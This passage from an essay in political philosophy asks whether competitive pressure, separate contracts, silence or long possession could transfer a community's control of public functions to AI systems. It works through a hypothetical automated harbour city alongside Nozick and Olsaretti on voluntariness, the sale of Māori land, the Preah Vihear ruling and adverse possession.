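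For Nozick, the proper remedy would be a contract in which each firm promised to keep human control if the others did. But competition law might well forbid it. The EU treaty prohibits agreements between companies that limit technical development, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete over how thoroughly they cleaned diesel exhaust. Nozick's minimal state would have no right to ban such a peaceful agreement. If a ban stopped the harbour's firms from staying at 10, they may have automated non-voluntarily even on his test, because someone with no right to narrow their options did so. This holds only if the firms would otherwise have made the agreement and kept to it, which is doubtful with 100 of them and newcomers free to undercut them all.

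The council could have required every firm to keep a human dispatcher. But the city would then have faced the same pressure from rival ports that a single firm faced from its rivals in the harbour, and removing that pressure would have taken a national law or a treaty.

### Whether a forced contract binds

Even if competition forced the last 29 firms to automate, their contracts may still be binding. Bornschein argues that if libertarians adopted Olsaretti's test and kept their own rule that only a voluntary agreement creates an enforceable obligation, courts could not enforce any contract that someone signed for lack of an acceptable alternative. Very poor people sign many such contracts, often with each other. If a lender could not enforce a loan to a poor woman, he would probably not make it, and she could not start the business that might lift her out of poverty.

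The same rule would hurt the freight firms it was supposed to protect. A supplier that could not enforce its contract with a desperate firm would demand payment in advance, and the firm would probably close sooner. The rule could also undermine joint attempts to resist competition. Bornschein gives the example of a worker with no acceptable alternative to his job, whose union wins him higher pay but requires him to pay dues. If he agrees because he needs the job, he has taken on the dues non-voluntarily. Likewise, a freight firm that joined a pact to keep human dispatchers because it could not survive outside the pact would have joined non-voluntarily.

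These consequences suggest that lacking an acceptable alternative should not be enough to release somebody from a contract. Gordon Barnes, another critic of Olsaretti, imagines a man lost in a desert who meets a traveller. She knows the way out and offers to let him follow. He has no alternative, but she has done him no injustice. Olsaretti suggests in reply that a forced exchange may be unjust only if the other party intentionally and avoidably contributes to the forcing. The traveller would do this if she let him follow only on condition that he worked for her at subsistence wages for ten years. Bornschein doubts that even she contributes to forcing him, since he has no choice because he is lost, but she did choose the terms of the offer, even though she did not get him lost.

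English courts have made a similar distinction in maritime rescue cases, where a rescuer may charge a person who has no choice, but not whatever he likes. In a 1903 case, a ship was drifting dangerously close to another in harbour, and the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's captain agreed. The court refused to enforce the price but awarded the tug £200 because it had done useful work.

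A supplier that sold scheduling software to a struggling firm at the usual price therefore has a good case for enforcing the contract. Its case would be weaker if it had demanded permanent control of the firm's lorries because it knew the firm would close without the software. The harbour's contracts look more like the ordinary sale. Bornschein also points out that a worker who can quit at any time has no continuing obligation to be released from. For the same reason, voluntariness hardly matters when a firm can cancel its contract next year, and matters most when somebody gives up a power permanently.

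Even if a contract is binding, it does not settle who should bear the losses that result from it. Olsaretti holds that people are responsible for the losses their choices bring only if they chose voluntarily. So an owner-driver who automated to save his house may owe the supplier its fee and still have a good reason to ask the city for help when the software makes his skills worthless.

### Pressure on developers, companies and states

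Workers in the AI industry face pressure from their employers as well as from competition. A July 2026 study by He and co-authors concerns 802 software developers whose employer had mandated the use of AI. Use under a mandate is weaker evidence of consent, because developers may use a tool they would not have chosen. But the mandate does not show that any particular developer used AI non-voluntarily. On Nozick's test, they acted voluntarily if the employer had a right to give the instruction, as employers usually do. On Olsaretti's test, a developer acted non-voluntarily only if she complied because refusing would have meant losing something she could not reasonably do without. A researcher could not tell this from usage records alone, and would have to find out what the developer would have lost by refusing and whether she would have used the tools anyway, as Wendy would have stayed in her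 city. Even an enthusiastic developer could not have consented to the handover on behalf of her employer, which owned the code and decided who or what would write it.

AI companies compete in something like the freight game. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the game, Anthropic replaced a promise to hold out whatever its rivals did with a promise to hold out only if it was well ahead of them.

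The change is good evidence that competition affects what a company is willing to promise, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had no acceptable alternative. By pausing, it might have lost customers and its place among the leading AI companies, but its leaders would still have had food and shelter. Rivals could also put it under this pressure without violating its rights, so by Nozick's test it acted voluntarily.

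Anthropic could argue on moral grounds that it had no acceptable alternative, since it thinks that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads. If it would be wrong to leave the frontier to less careful developers, pausing alone might be morally unacceptable. Olsaretti's view that the moral character of options matters allows this argument, but Colburn's version of the test excludes it. Colburn's restriction is attractive here because any laboratory that thinks poorly of its rivals could make the same argument, and each could then disclaim responsibility for a race they were all running. Anthropic also adds to the pressure on other companies whenever it releases a better model.

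Public appeals for a slower pace, such as the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, can help to show that people in a race would prefer that everyone slow down, as the freight firms prefer 10 to 8. But signing a letter is much easier than slowing down, so a signature does not prove that the signer would keep to an agreement. It also does not show that anybody was forced to race. In the freight game, even the first firm to automate would have signed a letter in favour of human dispatchers if it thought the letter would work, though the only pressure on that firm to automate was the prospect of earning 12.

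States may have the best claim to be acting under compulsion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states compete over AI because they have no authority above them and must protect themselves, and that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change this. They argue from strategy and history and do not measure the pressure on any government. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running a company that supplied AI developers with data, so both had reasons to take a race for granted. Still, a government that believes it must adopt AI or leave its people at a rival's mercy may be acting non-voluntarily on Olsaretti's test. As Hilda's case shows, this could be true even if the belief is mistaken.

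Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to restrain one another by threatening cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on datacentres, against any project that aims at unilateral dominance. On Nozick's test, a government that races because its rival is growing stronger does so voluntarily if the rival has a right to grow stronger. But a government that stops racing because the rival threatens to bomb its datacentres may not be stopping voluntarily, since Nozick denies that a country may attack a neighbour merely for becoming more powerful. Strangely, the test could therefore class the race as voluntary and the truce as forced, even if both governments hated the race and were relieved when it ended.

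## Whether individuals can give away what is held in common

Even if every firm and household in the harbour city chose freely, they may not have transferred control of the city, because it may not have been theirs to transfer. Lawyers have an old rule for this, *nemo dat quod non habet*, meaning that nobody can give what they do not have. If Ana lends her boat to a cousin and he sells it, the buyer usually has to return it, even if he bought it in good faith.

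The rule is harder to apply to things that several people have together. Three sisters who inherit a house in equal shares can each sell her third, and a buyer who collected all three would own the house. The forty members of a rowing club have no individual shares in its boathouse, so none of them can sell a fortieth of it. The club can sell the boathouse, but only by its own procedure, which usually means giving notice, holding a meeting and taking a vote. Collective title is a right like the club's. The group holds it as a group, and no member can transfer it alone.

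If a club is nothing more than its members, nobody is left to complain when all forty knowingly agree to the same sale. Locke thought an English village could divide its common land this way. Because the villagers held the land in common by agreement, he wrote, none could enclose any of it without the consent of all the others. But suppose each club member separately lets a friend store a kayak in the boathouse, until there is no room for the club's own boats. Every member has consented to something, but the club has not agreed to give up its boathouse. The harbour's households consented in much the same way when each renewed its own energy contract.

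The rule helps the residents only if the city already had a right of its own. The city had no right to keep its customers, but the council's power to make port rules did belong to it, and no resident had a share in that power that she could sell.

### How Māori land became something individuals could sell

In colonial New Zealand, Parliament passed laws that let individuals sell land their communities had held. Under Māori custom, families, sub-tribes (*hapū*) and tribes (*iwi*) decided collectively who could live on land, cultivate it and use its resources. *Māori Land Law in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) explains that people thought of themselves as belonging to the land, and that each generation was supposed to pass it on in as good a condition as they found it. Before 1840, some chiefs let Europeans settle in exchange for goods. Boast writes in *Te tango whenua* that the chiefs saw this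 as granting particular rights, which remained subject to Māori rights in the same land.

In the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the British Crown guaranteed the chiefs and tribes possession of their lands for as long as they wished to keep them, and reserved for itself the sole right to buy. By 1865 it had used this right to buy about two-thirds of the country, including nearly all of the South Island, so a large part of the loss came before individual titles existed. *The Crown's Engagement with Customary Tenure in the Nineteenth Century* (Riseborough and Hutton, 1997) reports that in the 1840s tribes often decided to sell openly and by consensus at large gatherings. Later, Crown agents increasingly bought from compliant chiefs, often in secret.

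One such purchase started a war. In 1859 Te Teira offered the governor land at Waitara, in Taranaki, and a senior chief, Wiremu Kīngi, forbade the sale on behalf of the community. The governor held that the owners of a piece of land could sell it and that a chief had no right to stop them. Fighting broke out in 1860. The government gave up the purchase three years later, then confiscated the land along with much of the rest of Taranaki.

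Parliament responded with the Native Lands Acts of 1862 and 1865, which ended the Crown's sole right to buy Māori land and set up the Native Land Court. The preamble to the first Act described giving up that right as a concession the Queen would make "in favour of the Natives". It also said that making the ownership of Māori land similar to British ownership would promote peaceful settlement and the advancement of Māori. Henry Sewell, then minister of justice, told Parliament more bluntly in 1870 that the Acts were meant to bring most of the North Island's Māori land within reach of colonisation and to break up the communal ownership on which Māori society rested.

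To convert a block of land, the court investigated who owned it under custom and issued those people with a certificate of title, which the governor then exchanged for a Crown grant. The grant gave them freehold title, so they could sell, lease or mortgage the land.

The 1865 Act allowed no more than ten names on a certificate, though hundreds of people might have rights in the block. Boast says the ten may have been meant as trustees for the others, but that in practice they became the legal owners. Many then sold. In Hawke's Bay, chiefs exchanged their interests for fencing wire, building materials, suits, cigars and brandy. Some ran up debts with traders and sold land to pay them. A commission of inquiry in 1873 rejected claims that settlers there had dealt fraudulently, but strongly criticised the court that had given the sellers legal title.

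Nobody had to take land to the court, but a few people who wanted to sell could bring a claim, and the rest then had to take part or risk being left off the title, as Riseborough and Hutton point out. Taking part was expensive. A survey alone could cost 20 to 25 per cent of a block's value, and Wī Pere, a chief from the Gisborne region, described people who had travelled so far and stayed so long that their debts for provisions equalled the value of the land. Like the freight firms, the owners might end up worse off by holding out alone than by joining in.

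In 1873 Parliament abolished the ten-owner rule and had the court record every owner. This did not restore the community's control, because buyers could now acquire the land one share at a time. Government agents bought as many shares in a block as they could, and the court then cut off a matching piece for the Crown. The agents often repeated this until almost none of the block was left.

Suppose 100 people have equal shares in 1,000 acres, and in each round the Crown buys out 30 per cent of the remaining owners. The first round takes 300 acres and leaves 70 owners with 700 acres. After five rounds, about 17 owners have 168 acres (1,000 × 0.7⁵). The owners never met to decide whether to sell the block, and in every round most of the remaining owners refused to sell. A defender could point out that 83 of the original 100 sold, but each of them was deciding only whether to keep a share in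 a block that was already shrinking.

The court issued titles to just over five million acres between November 1865 and June 1872. By Boast's figures, the Crown acquired about 4 million hectares in the North Island from 1870 to 1928, and private buyers perhaps another 1.5 to 2 million, together about half the island. Riseborough and Hutton calculate that by 1900, purchase, confiscation and legislation had extinguished customary title over about 54 million of New Zealand's 64 million acres. Māori freehold land now makes up about 5 per cent of the country.

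Later laws brought back some group control. From 1909, owners had to decide on sales at publicly notified meetings, although the government exempted its own purchases in 1913. Under the present Act, passed in 1993, selling a whole block generally requires the agreement of owners who together hold three-quarters of it.

### How the Waitangi Tribunal judges the sales

The Waitangi Tribunal is a standing commission of inquiry, set up in 1975, that hears claims that the Crown has breached the principles of the treaty. In several reports, its main criticism of the land laws is that they let individuals sell their interests but for decades gave the community no effective legal way to make decisions about its land. This criticism applies even where nobody tricked or forced the sellers. In its report on the Mangatū forest, near Gisborne, the Tribunal also found that the Crown specifically designed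 some of its actions in that district to destroy Māori control over their land (Waitangi Tribunal, 2021).

The Tribunal does not declare the old sales void, and it generally cannot recommend that private owners return land. The buyers' titles were valid under the law of the time, because Parliament had given the named owners a power to sell that no individual had under custom. In the Tribunal's view, the Crown did wrong by creating that power and owes the remedy.

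### The Mangatū claim

The owners of the Mangatū land had seen what could happen to land held in individual shares, and in 1893, at Wī Pere's urging, Parliament passed an Act that let them hold theirs through a single body, now the Mangatū Incorporation. The incorporation has lost only one piece of land, the 8,626 acres the Crown bought in 1961 for a forest that was supposed to reduce erosion in the hills and flooding downstream.

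The incorporation existed to act for its owners and agreed to the purchase, so this was not a sale by a few individuals. Clifford (2015), in the High Court judgment *Haronga v The Waitangi Tribunal*, reports the Tribunal's finding that the Crown had not acted reasonably and with the utmost good faith in obtaining that agreement, and that the owners had sold unwillingly, in the public interest. The Tribunal also found that the price was fair, so the owners had not lost money, but that they had suffered grave cultural and spiritual harm.

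Utmost good faith is a much stricter standard than an ordinary buyer has to meet, and the Tribunal applied it because the treaty had made the Crown and Māori partners. A software supplier in the harbour city owes a customer far less than that, though the council might owe the residents something closer to it.

Alan Haronga, who chaired the incorporation, asked the Tribunal to use its power to make recommendations about Crown forest land that can bind the government. The Tribunal declined to give the claim an urgent hearing until the Supreme Court ordered one in 2011. In 2013 it concluded that at least part of the land should go back to the incorporation's shareholders, but it refused to order its return. The law required substantial compensation to go with the land, and the Tribunal thought the land and compensation together would exceed the harm and be out of proportion to what the Crown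 was offering other claimants. The High Court overturned that decision in 2015, finding that the Tribunal had considered irrelevant factors.

In 2021 the Tribunal recommended returning all the Mangatū forest land in its district, with full compensation, to a trust for three customary groups. Waatea News' *Tribunal favours iwi over owners in Mangatu call* (2021) emphasised that the incorporation that sold land to the Crown in 1961 would not get it back itself. Haronga (2021), in *The Mangatu Remedies Inquiry (WAI 323/814)*, a letter to his relatives, welcomed the decision anyway. He explained that the three groups would govern the land as equals, without dividing it, and would split the money 68, 18 and 14 per cent. The recommendation would become binding after 90 days unless the parties reached a different settlement. The Crown still owned the land when the Tribunal made the recommendation,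 sixty years after buying it.

The choice of recipient matters because two collectives had a plausible claim. The registered shareholders' claim went back to titles the Native Land Court had created, while the tribal groups held customary rights older than the court. The Tribunal's decision suggests that the party that signed a transfer need not be the one that should get back what was transferred. If the harbour council had sold the port outright, for example, the residents might have a claim to it that the council did not. The decision does not show that customary title always outranks registered title, because the Tribunal was also responding to nineteenth-century breaches that had harmed many people besides the shareholders.

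### Applying this to AI

The Mangatū recommendation and the Tribunal's criticism of the land laws concern land, a treaty and a particular government, so applying them to AI goes beyond what the Tribunal decided. The closest resemblance is in the pattern of the sales. In both New Zealand and the harbour city, individuals made separate bargains, many willingly, and those who refused were worse off once others had accepted. The group could then no longer decide something it used to decide together.

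New Zealand's Parliament changed the title before most of the North Island sales, but no legislature has passed an Act dividing control of the future into individual shares. Without anything like the Act of 1865 to point to, the residents have a harder time identifying a wrongdoer, but it is also harder to show that control passed. The Hawke's Bay buyers got good title because a statute let ten people sell what hundreds had held. If no law has let a household sell its neighbours' say over the city's energy supply, the household's contract cannot have transferred that say, and a defender of the handover has to find something else that did.

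Ordinary law sometimes treats one person's consent as enough for a matter that affects several people. A woman who uploads her DNA to a genealogy website also reveals much about her cousins, whom nobody has asked. In 2018, police in California identified a serial killer through distant relatives who had uploaded theirs. A law that let AI systems take over a public service district by district, as each household ticked a box, would be closer to what New Zealand did. Legislators could pass such a law without thinking of it as a change of title.

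Another difference is that Māori communities survived, with their own leaders and a treaty to appeal to. Even so, they have had trouble establishing who speaks for whom. Four groups applied for the Mangatū land in 2012, and the Waitangi Tribunal had doubts about who represented one of them. In a separate dispute, the Tribunal found that a trust that signed a settlement deed in October 2021 had no mandate to settle for two of the groups whose interests were at stake. These disputes delay a remedy and can misdirect it, but they do not show that there was no title.

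A harbour city has a council and a country has a parliament, so each has someone who could make a claim or, within limits, agree to a transfer. Humanity has no such body, so even if it has a collective right to govern itself, nobody can sell that right or sue for its return. A two-year-old who inherits a house owns it even though she cannot sell it or sue for it herself. One could still object that a right no one can ever give up or enforce hardly looks like a right, because the law appoints someone to act for the child and nobody has that role for humanity.

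### People who took no part

Some people in the harbour city lost influence without making any bargain. Cohen raised the same problem about the Wilt Chamberlain example in his 1977 essay. People who stayed home keep their original shares, but Cohen replied that what they can do with those shares depends partly on what others have. A man who never watches basketball may have the same money as before, but if he wants the best house in town, he now has to outbid someone with $250,000. Great wealth can also give its owner power over others, including, Cohen noted, people not yet born. The fans may not have considered these effects when they paid their quarters to watch him.

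Nozick anticipated part of this objection in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he asked what would follow if the parties to an exchange had separately used their holdings in a way that narrowed a third person's options just as much. If a million fans had pooled their quarters and bought the house, the man who wanted it would have no complaint, so it is hard to see why he has one when Chamberlain buys it. Nozick also found it incomprehensible that envy of someone else's better position could give anybody a claim of justice.

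The reply works for the house, but it overlooks a difference that mattered to Cohen. A million people with a quarter each would rarely agree on what to do with the money, whereas Chamberlain can decide by himself. Concentrating the money therefore creates new power, even though the total is the same. Similarly, when thousands of households each give a program control of their heating, whoever runs the program can shift the whole city's demand in a second, which the households could never have organised to do.

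Nozick could still say that nobody has a right to have other people's holdings stay scattered. He may be right about a resident who merely has to live near a powerful company. But his reply assumes that people outside the exchange own no part of what is being sold. Under custom, land belonged to the hapū members left off a certificate of title as much as to those who sold it, so they were not outsiders to the sale. Before deciding whether harm to outsiders matters, then, one has to decide who the outsiders are. In the harbour city, that depends on whether the residents held control of the port together.

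The people who most clearly have not consented are those who come later, like the fifth of the harbour's referendum voters who had been children or lived elsewhere at the start. Locke held in the *Second Treatise* that a man's promises bind him but cannot bind his children. A child is born a subject of no government and may choose which one to join on reaching adulthood. But Locke let a father attach conditions to the land he leaves, so that a son who takes the land also accepts the government over it. He also observed that hardly anyone notices people consenting, because they come of age one at a time.

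On this account, a young woman who inherits a house in the harbour city may have to accept the heating contract that comes with it, but her parents could not sign away her part in governing the city, because it was never part of their estate. Locke's young adult can also refuse the inheritance and live under another government. If every port has automated, this freedom is about as useful as the offer of Mars in Nozick's story of the shareholders.

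Thomas Jefferson went further in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, arguing that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and take its produce without owning it or running it down. Jefferson calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He thought every law, constitution and public debt should therefore expire within about 19 years, when most of the people who had made it would be dead. If a fifth of the harbour's voters are replaced every ten years, the same reasoning gives the city a limit of about 31 years.

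Jefferson argued that each generation's power to repeal laws it dislikes is no substitute for an expiry date, because factions, bribery and other obstacles keep majorities from getting their way. The harbour example supports him, since the citizens used the notice clause but could not enforce it. An expiry date would have required the city to prepare to run the port by hand or vote to carry on, whether or not anyone was dissatisfied.

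Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that people who benefit from the improvements may owe something for them. A debt that financed a war of independence might fairly fall on the grandchildren. He also thought that property would become insecure if the laws behind it lapsed every 19 years. The harbour's young residents have inherited a port that handles twice the cargo, so they could reasonably be required to repay the loans that built it. But they could eventually pay off those loans, while they would have no way to end a permanent transfer of control.

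Collective title gives later generations a different kind of standing. A hapū's members in 2021 can claim land their ancestors lost because the hapū is still the same group, even though its members have changed. A court case in Nelson, at the top of the South Island, concerned such a title. The New Zealand Company had bought land there, and the Crown had agreed to reserve a tenth of it for the original owners and their descendants but failed to do so. According to the Department of Conservation's *Historic agreement for top of South Island land*, the High Court confirmed in 2024 that the Crown had held the land on trust and that it had always belonged to the descendants. RNZ's *‘Significant day’: Kaiteretere reserve returned to Te Here-ā-Nuku Trust* (2026) reports that a settlement Act returns 3,068 hectares to them, along with $420 million.

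A group that holds title collectively can still sell. The tribes that agreed to sales at open gatherings in the 1840s were exercising their title, and a rule that the group must keep everything forever would also let the dead control the living. Jefferson's usufruct suggests a middle position, in which each generation may let someone else use what it has, on terms the next generation can actually end, but may not hand over the thing itself. The council's resolutions fit this position on paper, and would have fitted it in practice if the city had kept enough planners.

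### What a group's agreement would require

If a group can consent, there has to be some way of telling whether it has. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a mathematical problem. Each person ranks a list of options and marks which ones she finds acceptable. A rule then determines which options have society's consent, which may be all of them or none. The paper is about choosing permissible options, including what an AI system may do without human approval, and does not discuss transfers of title. Its three reasons for withholding consent can still be applied to the harbour city.

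One reason is that too few people find an option acceptable. If *n* people take part and the threshold is a fraction α, an option passes only if at least α*n* of them accept it. Dong and colleagues leave α open, since some decisions may need 90 per cent and others only 40. They prove that only threshold rules both judge each option independently of the others and meet some basic conditions, such as treating all voters alike.

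Another reason is that an option would burden a united minority too heavily. A threshold doesn't account for this, because it counts someone who mildly dislikes an option the same as someone the option would ruin. Under what Dong and colleagues call the disapproval veto core, a group *S* blocks an option if no member finds it acceptable and all members prefer more than 1 − |*S*|/*n* of the list to it.

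Suppose 1,000 harbour residents consider five arrangements for the port: full human control, software that only advises, a handover the council can revoke, the same handover with a trained human reserve, and a permanent handover. Residents who all rank the permanent handover last prefer the other four-fifths of the list to it, so they can block it if they make up more than a fifth of all residents. This means 201 residents could stop an arrangement that the other 799 accept. They would need 401 to block their second-worst option too.

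The size of this veto depends on who writes the list of options. If the council offers only human control or permanent handover, opponents of the handover need more than half the city to block it, because they prefer only half the list to it. Padding the list could have the same effect. If four of eight options were slightly different permanent handovers, opponents who disliked all four equally would again need more than half the votes to block any of them. In New Zealand, the Native Land Court offered Māori owners either a freehold title with named owners or nothing. It gave them no option for the hapū to hold the freehold and make the decisions.

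The remaining reason to withhold society's consent from an option is that a clearly better one is available. An option that some people reject should not have society's consent when everyone accepts another. If all 1,000 residents accepted the revocable handover, a permanent one would fail even if 999 accepted it. This would make permanent handovers very hard to approve when the options include a revocable one that everyone accepts, though in a real city hardly any option is acceptable to everyone.

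These principles can conflict, because 201 residents might veto something nearly everyone else wants. Dong and colleagues therefore favour a version in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how much support that option has. They tested various rules on five datasets from political elections, moral dilemmas and ethical judgements about AI. Rules that could violate one of the principles in theory did so in every dataset. The tests compared the rules with one another but did not measure whether the people involved would have felt bound by the results.

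The harbour's households never gave collective consent under any of these rules. Nobody asked them to rank arrangements for the city, and renewing an energy contract does not show which arrangements a family would accept. The council's votes are better evidence, but the votes of seven or eight councillors on a berth schedule cannot show whether a fifth of the city would have rejected a permanent loss of control.

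The rules also count only people who are there to answer. A child born in the harbour's eleventh year cannot be among the 1,000, and giving her a proxy would raise the question of who appointed the proxy. The city could ask again every so often, as Jefferson wanted, and include her when she is old enough. It would have to keep the arrangement reversible until then, or her answer would make no difference.

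## Whether silence and time can transfer control

Nobody asked the harbour city's households to vote on the handover, but for most of the ten years hardly anyone objected. A defender of the handover could argue that this silence transferred control without a vote. Silence can express consent, as when nobody at a meeting speaks against a proposal. It can also bar a later complaint if other people have relied on it. And an owner who does nothing for long enough while somebody else openly uses his land may lose it, even if he never consented and nobody relied on his silence.

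### Silence as consent

Locke needed silence to count as consent, because hardly anybody has expressly agreed to be governed. He held in the *Second Treatise* that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to its government, whether they own land, lodge there, travel on the highway or are merely present. By this standard, a harbour resident who drives to work through automated traffic lights consents to automation.

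In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume replied that a poor labourer has no free choice to leave his country if he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. He compared the labourer to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, since he would drown if he left.

Hume also argued that living somewhere can express consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people think they owe allegiance to the government they were born under, so they are not choosing it. His best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. Somebody who moved to the harbour in the ninth year because she liked the automated port would be consenting in this way, but a man who grew up there and thinks automation is simply how ports work would not be.

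The philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that silence can express consent, but only under fairly strict conditions. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a company chairman who tells the board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", because everyone understood what silence would mean. Simmons requires that:

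- the situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows it;
- she has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do so;
- she knows when that period ends;
- objecting is reasonably easy;
- objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

If the chairman had asked objectors to show their dissent by turning a perfect back handspring, the board's silence would have meant nothing.

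Most households never read their energy notices, and the notices covered only each household's own heating. Few residents therefore knew that anyone was asking them to consent to the whole handover.

The notices did give households time and a way to object to their own contracts. The nearest equivalent for the city's affairs was the council's public votes, where any resident could have protested. But each resolution let the council withdraw the power, so a resident who stayed silent at a vote consented at most to a transfer that the council could reverse.

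Nobody could have known when it would be too late to object. The real deadline probably came when the last experienced planners left, but the council did not announce that their departure was a deadline.

Objecting was reasonably easy, at least at first. A household could opt out by filling in a form. Opposing the whole handover would have taken a campaign, but citizens of a democracy regularly organise those, and the harbour's residents eventually won a referendum.

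The consequences of objecting grew worse over time. In the second year, a family that opted out might have waited longer for a loan, but by the tenth year it could not get one. For some families this was as serious as the competitive disadvantage that freight firms faced when they refused to automate.

Early on, residents could object easily, but few understood what they might be losing. By the time many more understood, objecting had become difficult. A defender who relies on tacit consent needs a period when residents both knew what was at stake and could still object easily. There may have been one around the fifth year, but someone would still have had to ask them for their silence to count as consent.

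Simmons thinks Locke confused consenting with enjoying a benefit, which can also create obligations. A woman who joins a baseball game may be bound by the umpire's decisions without having agreed to them, because it would be unfair to enjoy the game and ignore its rules. Similarly, residents who have grown rich from the port may owe a fair share of its costs. But they do not give away the port by paying their share, just as the player does not give the umpire her bat by accepting his decisions.

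Others have tried to answer the objections to tacit consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats it as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. This would help the defender because the residents would have to explain their silence, but the unread notices would be a good explanation. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. On that definition, the port's systems may have had the city's consent for ten years and lost it on the day of the referendum. Such consent might make an arrangement legitimate while it lasts, but it cannot transfer control permanently, because it ends when people object.

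### The map of Preah Vihear

Silence can defeat a claim even when it is doubtful that anyone consented. The best-known example concerns Preah Vihear, an ancient temple on a cliff between Thailand and Cambodia. In 1904 Siam, as Thailand was then called, signed a boundary treaty with France, which controlled Cambodia's foreign relations. The treaty set the frontier along the watershed in the Dangrek mountains and left a joint commission to fix the exact line. The commission stopped meeting before it had approved a map. Siam lacked the means to make its own maps, so it had asked French officers to draw them. They finished eleven in 1907, one of which showed the temple in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the temple was on its side of the true watershed.

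France sent Siam fifty sets of the maps in 1908. Prince Damrong, the interior minister, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more for his provincial governors. In 1930 he visited the temple, where a French official received him under the French flag, and Siam did not protest. In Siam's view, its own survey of 1934–35 showed that the border on the map did not follow the watershed, but two years later its survey department produced another map that put the temple in Cambodia. In 1947 Thailand complained to a conciliation commission about several other stretches of the frontier but not this one. It did not challenge the map until 1958. By then its guards were at the temple, and it had repeatedly failed to answer French and Cambodian notes about them.

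Cambodia sued Thailand in 1959. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962) held by nine votes to three that the temple was in Cambodian territory and that Thailand had to withdraw its guards. By seven votes to five, the court also ordered Thailand to return any sculptures or other objects it had removed since 1954. Two of the five dissenting judges opposed that order only because Cambodia had asked for the objects too late.

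The court accepted that the map had no binding force when the French officers drew it, but held that Siam gave it force by accepting it, partly through silence. The judges relied on a Latin maxim that treats a silent person as consenting if he ought to have spoken and could have. They added a fallback argument that counts Thailand's conduct against it whether or not it ever consented. Even if Siam had not accepted the map in 1908, Thailand could no longer say so, because it had enjoyed a stable frontier for fifty years while France and Cambodia relied on its acceptance. *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Alfaro* notes that lawyers disagree about the scope and even the name of this principle, which is sometimes called "estoppel".

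*Dissenting Opinion of Sir Percy Spender* (1962) argues that the majority stretched the principle too far. Spender thought a state loses the right to dispute something only if it has clearly and unequivocally represented the opposite to another state, which was entitled to rely on that representation and did. He did not think Siam's silence about a map met that standard, and he believed the court had given Cambodia land that belonged to Thailand under the treaty. Lawyers still disagree about when silence is enough and whether the other side must have been harmed by relying on it.

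Some of the majority's reasoning would hurt the harbour city's case. Thailand claimed that only minor officials had seen the maps. The court found this untrue, and added that a government that shows such maps only to minor officials does so at its own risk. A council that left its suppliers' reports to junior staff could expect the same answer. The court also said that a state cannot reopen a frontier because an area has turned out to be more important than anyone suspected. Likewise, the city cannot complain just because it did not foresee how much would depend on the berth schedule.

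But Siam's ministers had a map that clearly showed the temple on the wrong side of the line, while nobody sent the residents anything that showed so plainly what they stood to lose. The court also stressed that the two countries had wanted a final settlement, and that a frontier would be precarious if either of them could reopen it at any time. The council's arrangement with its supplier was meant to be precarious, since either the resolution or the contract could be ended at six months' notice. A supplier that planned to keep the port for thirty years therefore had no good reason to take the council's silence as a promise.

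The supplier might still cite the council's silence in answer to smaller complaints. Suppose the supplier spent five years building a new control room because it believed the city would pay, and the council knew this and said nothing. The council could hardly refuse all payment once the room was finished, but it would still have the right to choose someone else to operate it.

### Possession without permission

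Hume rejected tacit consent, but he thought time could establish a ruler's authority without it. Most governments began by force, he wrote, and people at first obeyed them out of fear. Gradually they came to regard the conqueror's family as lawful rulers, because they thought long possession had given it a title that did not depend on their choice. Hume was describing what people believe, and they could be mistaken, but property law has a similar rule.

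Under that rule, which lawyers call adverse possession, a person who occupies somebody else's land for long enough may become its owner. Prescription similarly gives a person a right to use land, such as a right of way, usually after twenty years in England. The use must be open, so that the owner can notice it, and without his permission. Defenders of these rules argue that ownership should not stay in doubt forever, that witnesses die and papers get lost, and that the owner had years to act.

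The law favours people who use land without permission over those who asked first, because somebody who has permission accepts that the land belongs to someone else, and an owner has no reason to sue a person he has allowed in. In Cohen's example, a villager crosses a farm because the farmer tolerates it. In England, the villager might acquire a right of way if the farmer had simply put up with him for twenty years, but he would acquire nothing if the farmer had told him he was welcome to cross. Some landowners therefore post signs saying that walkers use a path with their permission.

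By the same reasoning, a system that uses a delegated power does so by permission, so it gains no title to that power over time. The harbour supplier has run the berth schedule for ten years under the council's resolutions, and running it for another ninety would bring the supplier no closer to owning it. The supplier's reports would also weaken any claim, because English law restarts the limitation period when an occupier acknowledges the owner's title in writing, and reporting to the council as its client is similar to such an acknowledgement.

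Once permission to use land ends, however, an owner who does nothing can lose it. The Graham family grazed cattle on about 25 hectares of Berkshire farmland under an agreement with a property company, which refused to renew it after 1983 because it hoped to build there. The family later asked for a new agreement, got no answer and went on farming. The company did nothing effective to stop them for more than twelve years. In 2002 the House of Lords held that the company had lost the land, worth millions of pounds, to the Grahams, who would willingly have paid for the grazing if asked. Parliament had already decided to make such claims much harder to win. If a squatter now applies to become the registered owner, the land registry notifies the existing owner, who can usually defeat the claim by objecting and then removing the squatter within two years.

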